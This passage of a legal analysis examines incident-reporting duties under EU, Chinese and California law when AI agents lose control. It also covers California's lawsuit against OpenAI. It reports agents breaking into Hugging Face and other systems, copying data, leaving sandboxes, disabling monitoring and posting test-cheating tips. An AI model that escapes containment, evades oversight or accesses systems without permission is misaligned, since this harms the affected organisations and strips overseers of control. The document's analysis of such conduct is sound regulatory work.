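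Even if OpenAI did report the wiki, this would not prove that it was required to. The incident does not fit any of the categories in Commitment 9 well, as The Next Web observed when OpenAI confirmed its role. The five-day category is the closest, because researchers found attempts to tamper with the site, but no account describes a serious breach resulting from them.

OpenAI also had good reasons to report an event that fell below the threshold. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky for a company to report a doubtful case. Hennis adds that OpenAI had just said publicly that standards for sharing such events needed to improve, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The Commission had also recently gained the power to impose fines, which was another reason to be cautious.

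The Commission's reaction is not evidence of a legal duty to report either, since a regulator can examine a voluntary report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) called the examination an investigation, but the Commission had announced no enforcement step.

### From briefings to formal requests

OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission in July, when The Indian Express reported that the EU was in talks with them. A briefing does not replace a report with the contents that Commitment 9 lists. OpenAI sent such a report about Hugging Face, according to Euractiv, but none of the accounts cited here mentions one from Anthropic.

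Some European politicians thought they had heard about the Hugging Face attack too late. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports. He said this before the AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August.

The AI Office used those powers for the first time on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Press accounts sometimes merge the two. Arab48, for example, describes the replies of more than 30 companies as concerning safety and security.

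Bot Mutiny, following Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests concerning the summer's break-ins. The AI Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the requests closely matches the first set in Mondaq's account, so these are probably the August requests and not a new step in October.

A request for information is an early stage of an inquiry and does not imply a breach. A company that answers with false, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine, and if the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Cornelißen quotes Regnier as saying publicly on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases, and notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

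The AI Office may not be able to do much of this quickly. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff at the end of July, according to TNW, and had struggled to get access to some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos. In October the Commission's scientific advisers expressed concern that many incidents may go unreported. The AI Office cannot request documents about an event it does not know about, and none of the monitoring then in place had detected the wiki agents before outsiders did.

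As of 19 October, there was no known finding that either company had broken the Act. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

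## China: when an AI system's own action is a cybersecurity incident

China's main rules on reporting incidents, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), do not mention artificial intelligence. The CAC issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Whether a company must report an incident under them depends on what happened to a network and the data on it. The company has to work out how much damage there was, and it may have only four hours to do so. It does not have to decide whether a model was on the market, whether somebody was testing it or whether it deceived its developer.

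The loss that triggers a report can be far smaller than in California. A direct loss of 5 million yuan, about $700,000, is generally enough to require a report even if nobody is hurt. An escape that damages nothing falls outside the Measures, but China's rules on product defects and personal information can require a report before any damage happens.

### Harm to a network and harm to the public

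In its published answers to journalists, the CAC defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks and information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. An event must meet both parts of the definition.

Neither part mentions death or injury. The Measures may therefore apply if an agent deletes a warehouse's stock records and the business closes for a week, even though nobody is hurt. They probably do not apply if a robot at the same warehouse breaks a worker's arm without harming any network or data.

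*China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, interprets the second part of the definition as limiting the duty to incidents that affect China's public interest, so a break-in that affects only one company may not count. But the grading guide annexed to the Measures treats certain amounts of damage as generally serious enough to count, and a single company's losses can reach some of them.

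### The four grades and their thresholds

The grading guide sorts incidents into four grades: ordinary, relatively major, major and particularly major. English translations name the grades differently. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, for example, calls the second-lowest grade "major", a name most law firms use for the grade above it.

The table gives the main figures for the top three grades, mostly from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), which includes a full translation of the guide. Each figure is a minimum, so a loss of exactly 5 million yuan counts.

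| Kind of damage | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) | 100 million yuan (about $14 million) |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
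| Disruption of water, power, transport, medical care or other daily needs | 30% of the people in a city-level region, or 100,000 people | 50% of the people in a city-level region, or 1 million people | 50% of the people in a province, or 10 million people |
| Important government or news websites go offline | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |

An ordinary incident poses some threat or has some effect but does not reach the next grade. Latham & Watkins notes that meeting any one threshold is enough, so an incident doesn't have to involve both a financial loss and a leak.

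Published versions of the guide disagree on two points. For disruption of daily needs, Morgan Lewis puts the threshold for the major grade at 10 million people, while Latham & Watkins puts it at 1 million. The lower number is more likely to be right, because 10 million is already the threshold for the highest grade. For infrastructure in the relatively major grade, *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), written for Japanese companies by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, gives 30 minutes for a total stoppage and two hours for a stoppage of the main functions. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) gives 10 and 30 minutes, as do the other two law firms. An operator that plans for the shorter times will be covered under either version.

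The infrastructure thresholds apply to few companies. Latham & Watkins describes operators of critical information infrastructure as enterprises that run such systems and have received notice of their status from the authorities. An AI laboratory without that status would not meet these thresholds if its own servers went down for an hour.

*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, identifies disruption of daily needs, theft of important data and large leaks of personal information as the criteria most relevant to ordinary companies. For an agent that deletes files, the threshold for direct economic loss is probably more relevant. The leak threshold would not cover a customer database that an agent deleted without copying, however many people were in it. A broader criterion in the guide covers the loss or alteration of a relatively large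 amount of personal information, but only if the incident also poses a significant threat to national security and social stability.

### Important data, threats and tampered websites

Under Article 5 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, China protects data according to their importance to the economy and society and the harm that altering, destroying, leaking or misusing them could cause. The higher classes are "important data" and "core data".

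Mayer Brown says that any leak or theft of important data makes an incident at least "relatively major", and that core data make it at least "major". The guide itself, as Morgan Lewis translates it, also requires the leak to pose a serious threat to national security and social stability. An authority may well presume such a threat whenever important data are involved, so the two readings will often lead to the same classification. They would differ if an agent copied a file of important data to a secure server and the company deleted the copy within minutes.

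Each grade also has a general category for other incidents that threaten or affect national security, social order, the economy or the public interest to the relevant degree. Because a threat is enough, a company may have to assess the harm an incident could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. For example, an agent might take over a server that controls traffic lights, change a password and stop. The direct loss would be small, but the threat might raise the incident to the relatively major grade.

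However, the threat affects only the incident's grade. The event must first be a cybersecurity incident, which requires harm to a network, a system, data or an application. Changing the password on the traffic server probably meets this requirement, because the operator has lost control of the server. If the agent had only found the login page, there would be no incident to grade.

The guide also covers websites and platforms that attackers have tampered with to spread illegal and harmful information. Such an incident is relatively major if the material stays on a home page for 30 minutes or on another page for two hours, if people forward it 1,000 times on social platforms, or if it gets 10,000 views or clicks. This criterion fits the German wiki badly. The agents' messages stayed up for much longer than two hours, but tips on cheating in tests are not obviously illegal information, and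 the agents made most of their posts with an editing function open to anyone.

The July attack on Hugging Face would be a closer case if it had happened to a similar platform in China. The agents harmed its systems and copied its data, so it would meet the first part of the definition. But nobody has reported a loss near 5 million yuan or a leak affecting a million people. It would probably be an ordinary incident, unless the CAC thought a break-in at a platform so many developers rely on posed a relatively serious threat to the economy.

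### Who reports, to whom and how fast

Operators must report only incidents in the top three grades, according to Morgan Lewis and JETRO. Latham & Watkins reads the Measures as technically requiring a report within four hours even for an ordinary incident. That reading is probably wrong, because section 4, in China Law Library's translation, requires operators to grade an incident first and then report it if it falls in one of the three higher grades.

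| Network operator | First report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The authority that protects infrastructure in its sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government body or an institution under it | Its own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
| Any other network operator | The CAC's office in its province | 4 hours |

These are maximum times, and the operator should report sooner if it can. If the incident is major or particularly major, whoever receives the report must pass it to the national authorities within 30 minutes for infrastructure and within an hour in other cases.

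Latham & Watkins thinks the reporting period probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. China Law Library's translation supports this, but it leaves open what happens if the operator learns of a break-in on Monday and discovers on Thursday that the loss exceeds 5 million yuan. A cautious operator would report as soon as that grade looked likely.

An operator can rarely find out within four hours why an agent acted as it did, but the Measures let it limit the first report to the organisation and systems involved, the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far, and what it has done in response. It can report the rest later, including the likely causes, the route of any attack and possible further harm. China Law Library gives 24 hours for this second part, JETRO gives 72, and Mayer Brown says only that the operator should supply it promptly. Until the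 CAC clarifies the deadline, 24 hours is the safer assumption.

The operator has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full review covering the cause, the damage, who was responsible and the lessons learned. It must also report important new findings in the meantime. The authorities could therefore receive a report of an unexplained break-in and learn only later that an AI agent carried it out. The operator can decide whether to report without knowing this, because the incident's grade depends on its effects.

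Mayer Brown warns that an incident below the thresholds may still be reportable under the rules for particular industries. The Measures also require an operator to go to the police if it suspects a crime. A break-in by an unknown AI agent looks to its victim like one by a human hacker, so the victim will often have reason to call the police even when it need not report to the CAC.

JETRO doubts that many Japanese companies in China will ever have to report under the Measures, because they handle limited amounts of important data and personal information. The same is probably true of many small companies that use AI agents.

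### Is an agent's unprompted act a listed cause?

The definition names five kinds of cause: human factors, attacks on the network, vulnerabilities or hidden dangers in it, defects or failures in software or hardware, and force majeure. The Chinese text adds "and other factors" (等因素), so a cause does not have to be on the list.

An agent's unprompted act would usually fit the list anyway. When an agent exploits a flaw to enter somebody's server, that network has been attacked, and the text does not specify whether the attacker must be a person. For the developer, the same event may be a software defect, because the agent did something the developer had not intended. There is often a human factor too, as in Anthropic's three cases, where a partner had left the internet connection open.

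The Measures don't make the duty to report depend on which cause led to the incident. A developer's objection that its agent had no defect and did exactly what its training encouraged therefore matters little for reporting, though it could matter in a dispute over who should pay for the damage.

### Where the national standard would place it

The operator must also state the type of incident. The CAC says it based the grading guide on GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for classifying incidents, and JETRO adds that operators can use the same standard to decide the type. The CAC's online report form, which JETRO reproduces in Japanese, lists nine types: malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, equipment or facility failures, operations that break rules, hidden security dangers, abnormal incidents, force majeure and others. The standard puts incidents involving unlawful content in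 a separate class, which does not depend on loss of control.

None of the nine types is specific to AI. The following is one plausible way to classify AI agents' actions, based on the ordinary meaning of the types' names.

| What the agent did | Likely type |
|---|---|
| Exploited a flaw to enter a company's server | Cyberattack |
| Copied a private file, or deleted a database against instructions | Data security |
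| Crashed a service by installing faulty code | Equipment or facility failure |
| Used a real password for something company rules forbid | Operation that breaks rules |
| Left its sandbox and browsed the internet | Abnormal incident |
| Revealed in a test that the sandbox had a gap | Hidden security danger |

Choosing an incident type on the form does not create a duty to report, even though the last two types seem to cover harmless events. The form also has a box for ordinary incidents, which operators do not have to report, so they can clearly use it to report more than the Measures require. A developer could report an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing else, but would not have to.

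A single event can also fit several types. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack, copied private data and revealed a hidden danger in OpenAI's own test environment. Whether an event must be reported depends on its grade, and the choice of type affects how the authorities sort the report.

### The developer, the victim or both

The duty falls on network operators that build or run a network in China or provide services through one there. Morgan Lewis notes that this includes foreign companies.

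If an agent damages a company's network, that company is the obvious one to file the report, because it owns the network and knows what it lost. The form has to include details of the organisation where the incident happened, which also suggests that the victim should report.

It is less clear that the agent's developer must report as well. The CAC's Chinese definition refers to harm to networks and information systems without specifying whose. A developer that provides an online service in China is a network operator, so on a literal reading it could have to report damage its agent did on somebody else's network. China Law Library's English translation might suggest that each operator is responsible only for its own network, because it refers to harm to networks, systems or data "maintained by network service providers", but those words are not in the Chinese definition.

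The narrower reading still seems better, because the rest of the Measures is written for a reporter who can describe the affected systems, protect the scene and repair the damage afterwards. A developer can do little of this on someone else's server. But the developer would have its own duty to report if the agent also did enough harm to the developer's network. OpenAI's agents, for example, gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Under the Chinese rules, a developer in that position would have to grade the harm to its own systems.

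The Measures do not explain how to grade one event that affects several networks. Suppose an agent causes losses of 2 million yuan at each of three companies. No single loss reaches 5 million yuan, but the total does. The guide grades "incidents", not each operator's share of them, which favours adding the losses. However, each company may know only about its own loss, and the developer may be the only one able to calculate the total.

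Some developers will have a contractual duty to tell their customers about incidents. Operators must require companies that provide them with network security, system operation or maintenance services to tell them promptly about incidents and help report them. An AI company whose agent looks after a customer's servers probably provides such a service. It would then have to tell the customer what its agent had done, and the customer would report to the authorities.

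### Reporting a defect before it does harm

The Measures mostly apply after damage has occurred. The Network Data Security Management Regulations (网络数据安全管理条例), issued by the State Council in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2025, can require a report before then. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations that process data over networks must report to the authorities within 24 hours if they discover security defects, vulnerabilities or other risks in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest.

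Latham & Watkins argues that this duty is broader than the Measures in one respect, because it covers risks that have not yet caused harm. It also gives the company more time, perhaps because a discovered weakness is less urgent than a break-in. The duty has no minimum loss or number of victims, but the possible harm must be of a public kind.

This is China's closest equivalent to a duty to report near misses. Suppose a developer finds in a test that its agent, which several power companies already use, can bypass the limits on what it may control. No power station has been affected, so there is no incident under the Measures. But the weakness could threaten the public interest, and the developer might have to report it within 24 hours.

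Applying this to loss of control raises two difficulties. The first is whether a model's behaviour can be a "security defect". The term suits a software gap that lets an attacker in and that a developer can find and repair. An agent that occasionally switches off its own monitoring may have no such gap. But customers who rely on it are exposed in much the same way, and Latham & Watkins mentions defects and vulnerabilities as examples of risks, so the duty is not clearly limited to ordinary bugs.

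The other question is whether there is a product or service. An agent that customers can use over the internet almost certainly qualifies. A research prototype that never leaves the laboratory is harder to describe as either, and the developer could argue that the problem it discovered is in an experiment. That argument fails if a model the developer sells has the same weakness.

Both agents in OpenAI's October cases weakened monitoring and ran on released models. If a company in China provided those models, it would have to consider whether the behaviour revealed a defect serious enough to threaten the public. The defect probably would not be that serious if the failure was confined to one internal tool, but it might be if the same tendency appeared in copies of the agent used by hospitals or banks.

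### Personal data that may have leaked

Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law can apply to much smaller events, because it sets no minimum number of people affected. In JETRO's translation, an organisation handling personal information must act at once and notify the authorities and the people concerned if the information has been leaked, changed or lost, or may be.

Under Article 57, the words "may do so" mean that a real possibility of a leak is enough to trigger the duty. This matters when an agent has entered a database and nobody can tell what it read. Under the Measures, by contrast, the company would have to estimate how many people's information leaked and compare the number with 1 million. A company need not notify individuals if it has effectively prevented harm from the leak, but the authorities can order it to do so if they think harm is still possible.

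The wording of the laws suggests that the Measures' threshold of 1 million people does not limit Article 57. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 29 of the Data Security Law both require companies to report "according to regulations", which leaves room for thresholds. Article 57, as JETRO quotes it, does not include that phrase. The threshold might still seem to apply, because JETRO describes the Measures as filling in the details of all three laws' reporting duties, and Mayer Brown says that they create no new substantive obligations. But a company whose agent exposed 500 customers' records should not rely on the Measures as a reason not to report.

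Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, a company that discovers a weakness in its data security must fix it immediately. Once a data-security incident has happened, the company must tell users and report to the authorities. If an agent could have reached a database but did not, the company would therefore have to fix the weakness but would not have to report it under this article.

The industry and information technology sector has a broader definition of a data incident. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data-security incidents covers data that has been altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, if this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. Harm to one organisation's rights is enough, even without a wider effect on society, so an agent that copied a manufacturer's private designs could easily meet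 the definition. The incident would still have to be graded under the plan's own four grades.

The three main duties can be compared as follows.

| Duty | What triggers it | Must damage have happened? | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident Measures | An incident of the relatively major grade or above | Yes | 1, 2 or 4 hours |
| Network Data Security Management Regulations | A risk in a product or service that threatens national security or the public interest | No | 24 hours |
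| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss of personal information | No | Immediate action; the article sets no number of hours |

### What the AI-specific texts add

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20, on AI, commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO describes it as a statement of principle that creates no direct legal obligations for most companies. Article 20 does not require anyone to report AI incidents, although later rules could build on its reference to risk monitoring.

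The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, deals with loss of control more directly and includes preventing it among its principles. But the framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. The national cybersecurity standards committee's emergency-response guide for generative AI services is also only recommended practice. Either text might influence which precautions an authority considers reasonable, but neither can replace the thresholds in the Measures.

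The binding duties therefore come from general rules on networks and data. Neither the CAC's answers to journalists nor the law firms' guides discuss incidents caused by an AI agent or describe a company reporting one. Applying these rules to loss of control relies on their wording, which the CAC could read more broadly or more narrowly.

### Penalties, leniency and developers abroad

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. The main provision for failures to report is Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law. JETRO explains that before the amendment, the authorities could fine a company only if it refused to correct a violation or the violation had endangered cybersecurity. They can now fine it for the violation alone. If the consequences are serious, such as a very large leak or the loss of some functions of critical infrastructure, they can fine the company up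 to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the individuals responsible up to 1 million yuan each.

An operator that reports an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or conceals it, faces a heavier penalty if this leads to serious harm. The authorities may reduce the penalty or impose none if the operator had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the damage and reported on time. All four conditions matter, so a prompt report alone does not protect a company that ran an agent carelessly. The possibility of a reduced penalty does give a company with good precautions a reason to report when it is unsure of the incident's grade.

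A developer outside China may have no reporting duty there. If an American company's AI agent broke into a server in Shanghai, the server's owner would be the network operator. The American company would be one only if it ran a network in China or provided a service through one. The Network Data Security Management Regulations apply mainly to data processing within China, though they also cover some processing abroad of personal information about people in China.

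But a foreign developer could still be liable for what its agent did in China, even if the developer never had to report the incident there. Article 77 of the amended Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities hold foreign organisations and individuals liable for endangering China's cybersecurity and, if the consequences are serious, freeze their assets. JETRO notes that this liability no longer requires an attack on critical infrastructure. Article 2 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations similarly provides for liability when data processing abroad harms China's national security, the public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

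## Other duties and voluntary disclosure when no AI incident report is due

A company can correctly conclude that it has no AI incident to report and still have to disclose information. Some duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice apply on a schedule or when risk changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. Laws on data breaches and network security depend on what happened to the data or the service, so it rarely matters whether the intruder was an AI agent. A state can also sue a company over an event that the company did not have to report.

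### California: duties that need no incident

The duties in this table come from SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), except for data-breach notices, which come from California's Civil Code.

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, sent to Cal OES | Large frontier developer | The calendar: every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets in writing | A model's tendency to get round oversight inside the company |
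| Published safety framework | Large frontier developer | A yearly review; any material change, within 30 days | That the company has changed its safeguards, and its stated reason |
| Transparency report | Frontier developer; only large ones must summarise risk assessments | Release of a new or substantially modified model | What the developer's assessments found before release |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Frontier developer | Any statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Nothing directly, since the ban does not force a company to speak |
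| Whistleblower protection | Frontier developer | An employee's reasonable belief that there is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Events the company chose not to report |
| Data-breach notice | Organisation that was entered | An unauthorised person acquires Californians' unencrypted personal information | Whose data the agent took |

Of these, the summaries sent to Cal OES are the most likely to show an oversight failure that hurt nobody. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, so an assessment that ignored an agent switching off a monitor would be hard to defend. If OpenAI keeps to the default schedule, then by early January 2027 Cal OES should receive a summary that takes account of the agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October.

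But the developer summarises its own assessment, and SB 53 does not specify what the summary must include. A summary could describe the general risk of evasion and leave out the event that prompted the concern. Cal OES has no express power to ask for more. The provision that lets it pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature and the governor does not mention the summaries. Its yearly anonymised report will cover only critical safety incidents, so lawmakers might never learn what the summaries contain.

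It is also unclear how much internal use a developer will assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it publishes to comply with SB 53, applies its risk processes to models released outside the company but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

Even if a company does not have to report an escape, the escape can be evidence that it broke its own framework. Breaking the framework and failing to report each carry a maximum penalty of $1 million, which applies only to large developers. How much this matters depends on how specific the framework is. In its framework, OpenAI commits to investigating and escalating potential incidents "as appropriate", which would be difficult to breach.

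SB 53's ban on false statements matters most after an event has become public. A company that knew one of its models had left the test environment could break the law by announcing that its models could not do so, if the statement concerned catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For these rules, but not for the duty to report to Cal OES, the law defines those incidents slightly more broadly and counts theft of model weights even if it results only in property damage. An engineer who told the Attorney General about a harmless escape might not meet the "specific and substantial danger" test, but would probably be protected if they reasonably believed that the company had unlawfully failed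 to report it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the disclosures made through it with their directors every quarter.

Under the Civil Code, the company that owns the data must notify affected Californians within 30 days of discovering a breach, and must also tell the Attorney General if more than 500 are affected. A company that stores or maintains the data for somebody else must tell the owner immediately. An AI company's objection that its agent is not a "person" who acquired anything seems unlikely to work, since the company is a legal person and may end up holding the data. Notice is required only if data is acquired, so an agent that deleted a customer list without copying it would not trigger the requirement.

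### European Union: the organisation that was entered usually reports

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data breach notice (GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to use the data, normally the organisation that was entered | A security breach that leads to loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
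| Significant-incident notice (NIS2 Directive) | The organisation that was entered, if the directive covers its services | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act report | The maker of the flawed product | A malicious actor exploits the flaw, or a severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
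| Update to the Model Report (Code of Practice) | A developer that signed the Code | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Five business days after the update |
| Answer to an information request (AI Act) | The developer | A request from the Commission, with or without an incident | Set in the request |

Of these other duties, the GDPR's breach notice is the one a loss-of-control event is most likely to trigger. Unlike California's breach law, the GDPR counts the loss of personal data as a breach, so if an agent deleted a French shop's only customer database, the shop might have to notify its data protection authority. The shop doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put customers at risk, but it must still keep a record that the authority can inspect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting these notices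 to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so a company should check which version is in force.

The GDPR duty can also fall on the developer. It could fall on OpenAI, for example, if the OpenAI research cluster that its own agents entered held personal data covered by the GDPR. A developer whose agent handles personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether to notify the authority.

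NIS2 applies to organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. An agent that took over a hospital's server and did nothing with it could still trigger a notice, because possible disruption is enough. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, rules from 2024 also make an incident significant if it could cause a direct loss above €500,000 (or 5% of yearly turnover, if lower) or the theft of the company's trade secrets. The theft of private code can therefore be reportable even if every service stays online. NIS2 also lets organisations report near misses voluntarily.

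Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, the maker of a product may have to report a flaw that an agent exploits, even if the maker neither built the agent nor suffered the break-in. For example, if an agent exploits an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program, the program's maker may have to report the flaw to national cybersecurity authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty began on 11 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

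The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. An agent looking for clues about its test score is not obviously malicious. But the maker can rarely determine within 24 hours who or what exploited the flaw, and the category for severe incidents does not require a malicious actor. A maker would therefore be unwise to withhold a report because the intruder may have been a well-meaning agent.

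The deadlines for the first three notices start when the company that must give notice learns of the problem. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the AI Act expressly requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent entered its systems. If the organisation has not noticed and the developer does not tell it, the organisation's own notice will also be delayed. Australia's government, for instance, learned of the June break-in at its health portal only in September.

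### What the AI Office can learn without an incident report

In its Model Report to the AI Office, a signatory of the Code explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. If it relied on monitoring to limit those risks and an agent then switched the monitoring off, that reasoning may no longer hold, and the signatory would have to update the report even though the event harmed nobody. Signatories must also generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

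These updates are the EU's closest equivalent to the summaries that California receives every three months. They probably reveal more, because the provider has to explain what changed and whether the risks are still acceptable. But a Model Report covers a model on the market, so the AI Office would learn of a prototype's escape this way only if the escape also cast doubt on a released model.

If the Commission knows enough about an event to ask about it, it can demand information from the company even if the company thinks it didn't have to report the event. The Commission did this in August, when it sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

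### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also used his subpoena power to demand information from OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates a subpoena to October. Both may be right, because the complaint refers to "subpoenas".

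On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this is the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks, and several other attorneys general are investigating.

The California Attorney General's complaint cites two laws on its first page. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges under this law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint's introduction contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with the warning signs it allegedly ignored or missed in the weeks before the attack.

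The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means an interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the suit argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and anyone online. Reuters reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services.

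Neither the first page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and press accounts of the two claims report no allegation that OpenAI broke it. The state could still be relying on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it pursue a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. But according to IBTimes UK, the state is requesting penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which suggests that the state isn't suing directly under SB 53.

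The Unfair Competition Law was probably easier to use than SB 53. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the published framework, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to one of these. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can make the simpler argument that the assurances were likely to mislead the public. The state also alleges in the introduction that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but a company's internal policies may contain much more than its framework.

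The complaint cites over 80 admitted losses of control, but public statements about the suit describe these cases differently. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", while his office called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An agent that ignores a restriction and posts a message on an internal server may be out of control without attacking anybody. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

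Still, the state appears to have obtained the figure through the Attorney General's investigation, not through a report under SB 53. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also alleges OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

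OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, Broadband Breakfast reports. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. He also said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA.

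His point about other companies has some support. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months afterwards. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### Liability when no report was due

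In California, a company may be liable for an event that it doesn't have to report. SB 53 requires a report only if the event fits one of four categories. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law depends on whether a business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive, and a nuisance claim depends on whether the conduct unreasonably interfered with something the public shares. Neither claim requires a death or $1 billion in damage.

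Under section 5(c) of SB 53, the act's duties add to those under other laws, and existing rights and remedies are preserved. Cal OES's opinion that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold is therefore not a defence to Bonta's suit. Filing a report would not have protected OpenAI from it either.

The suit also shows how small the statutory penalties can be. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. The state might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. A court order changing how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company, as would disgorgement, which would make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

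In the EU, people can claim compensation under the GDPR for unlawful handling of their personal data, even if the event was not a serious incident under the AI Act. A new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner might have a claim even though nobody had to report the deletion to an authority.

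### OpenAI's procedure for deciding what to report

Section 2.6 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles a possible incident internally. An alert can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. OpenAI then uses its AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. Staff investigate the cause and impact, and the company considers whether a law requires a report.

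OpenAI also considers whether other "external outreach is advisable, including under any voluntary commitments". So its procedure allows disclosure without a legal duty, but the framework gives no criteria for when it is advisable. The framework also omits the response plan's definitions, which the company describes as broad and designed for operational decisions.

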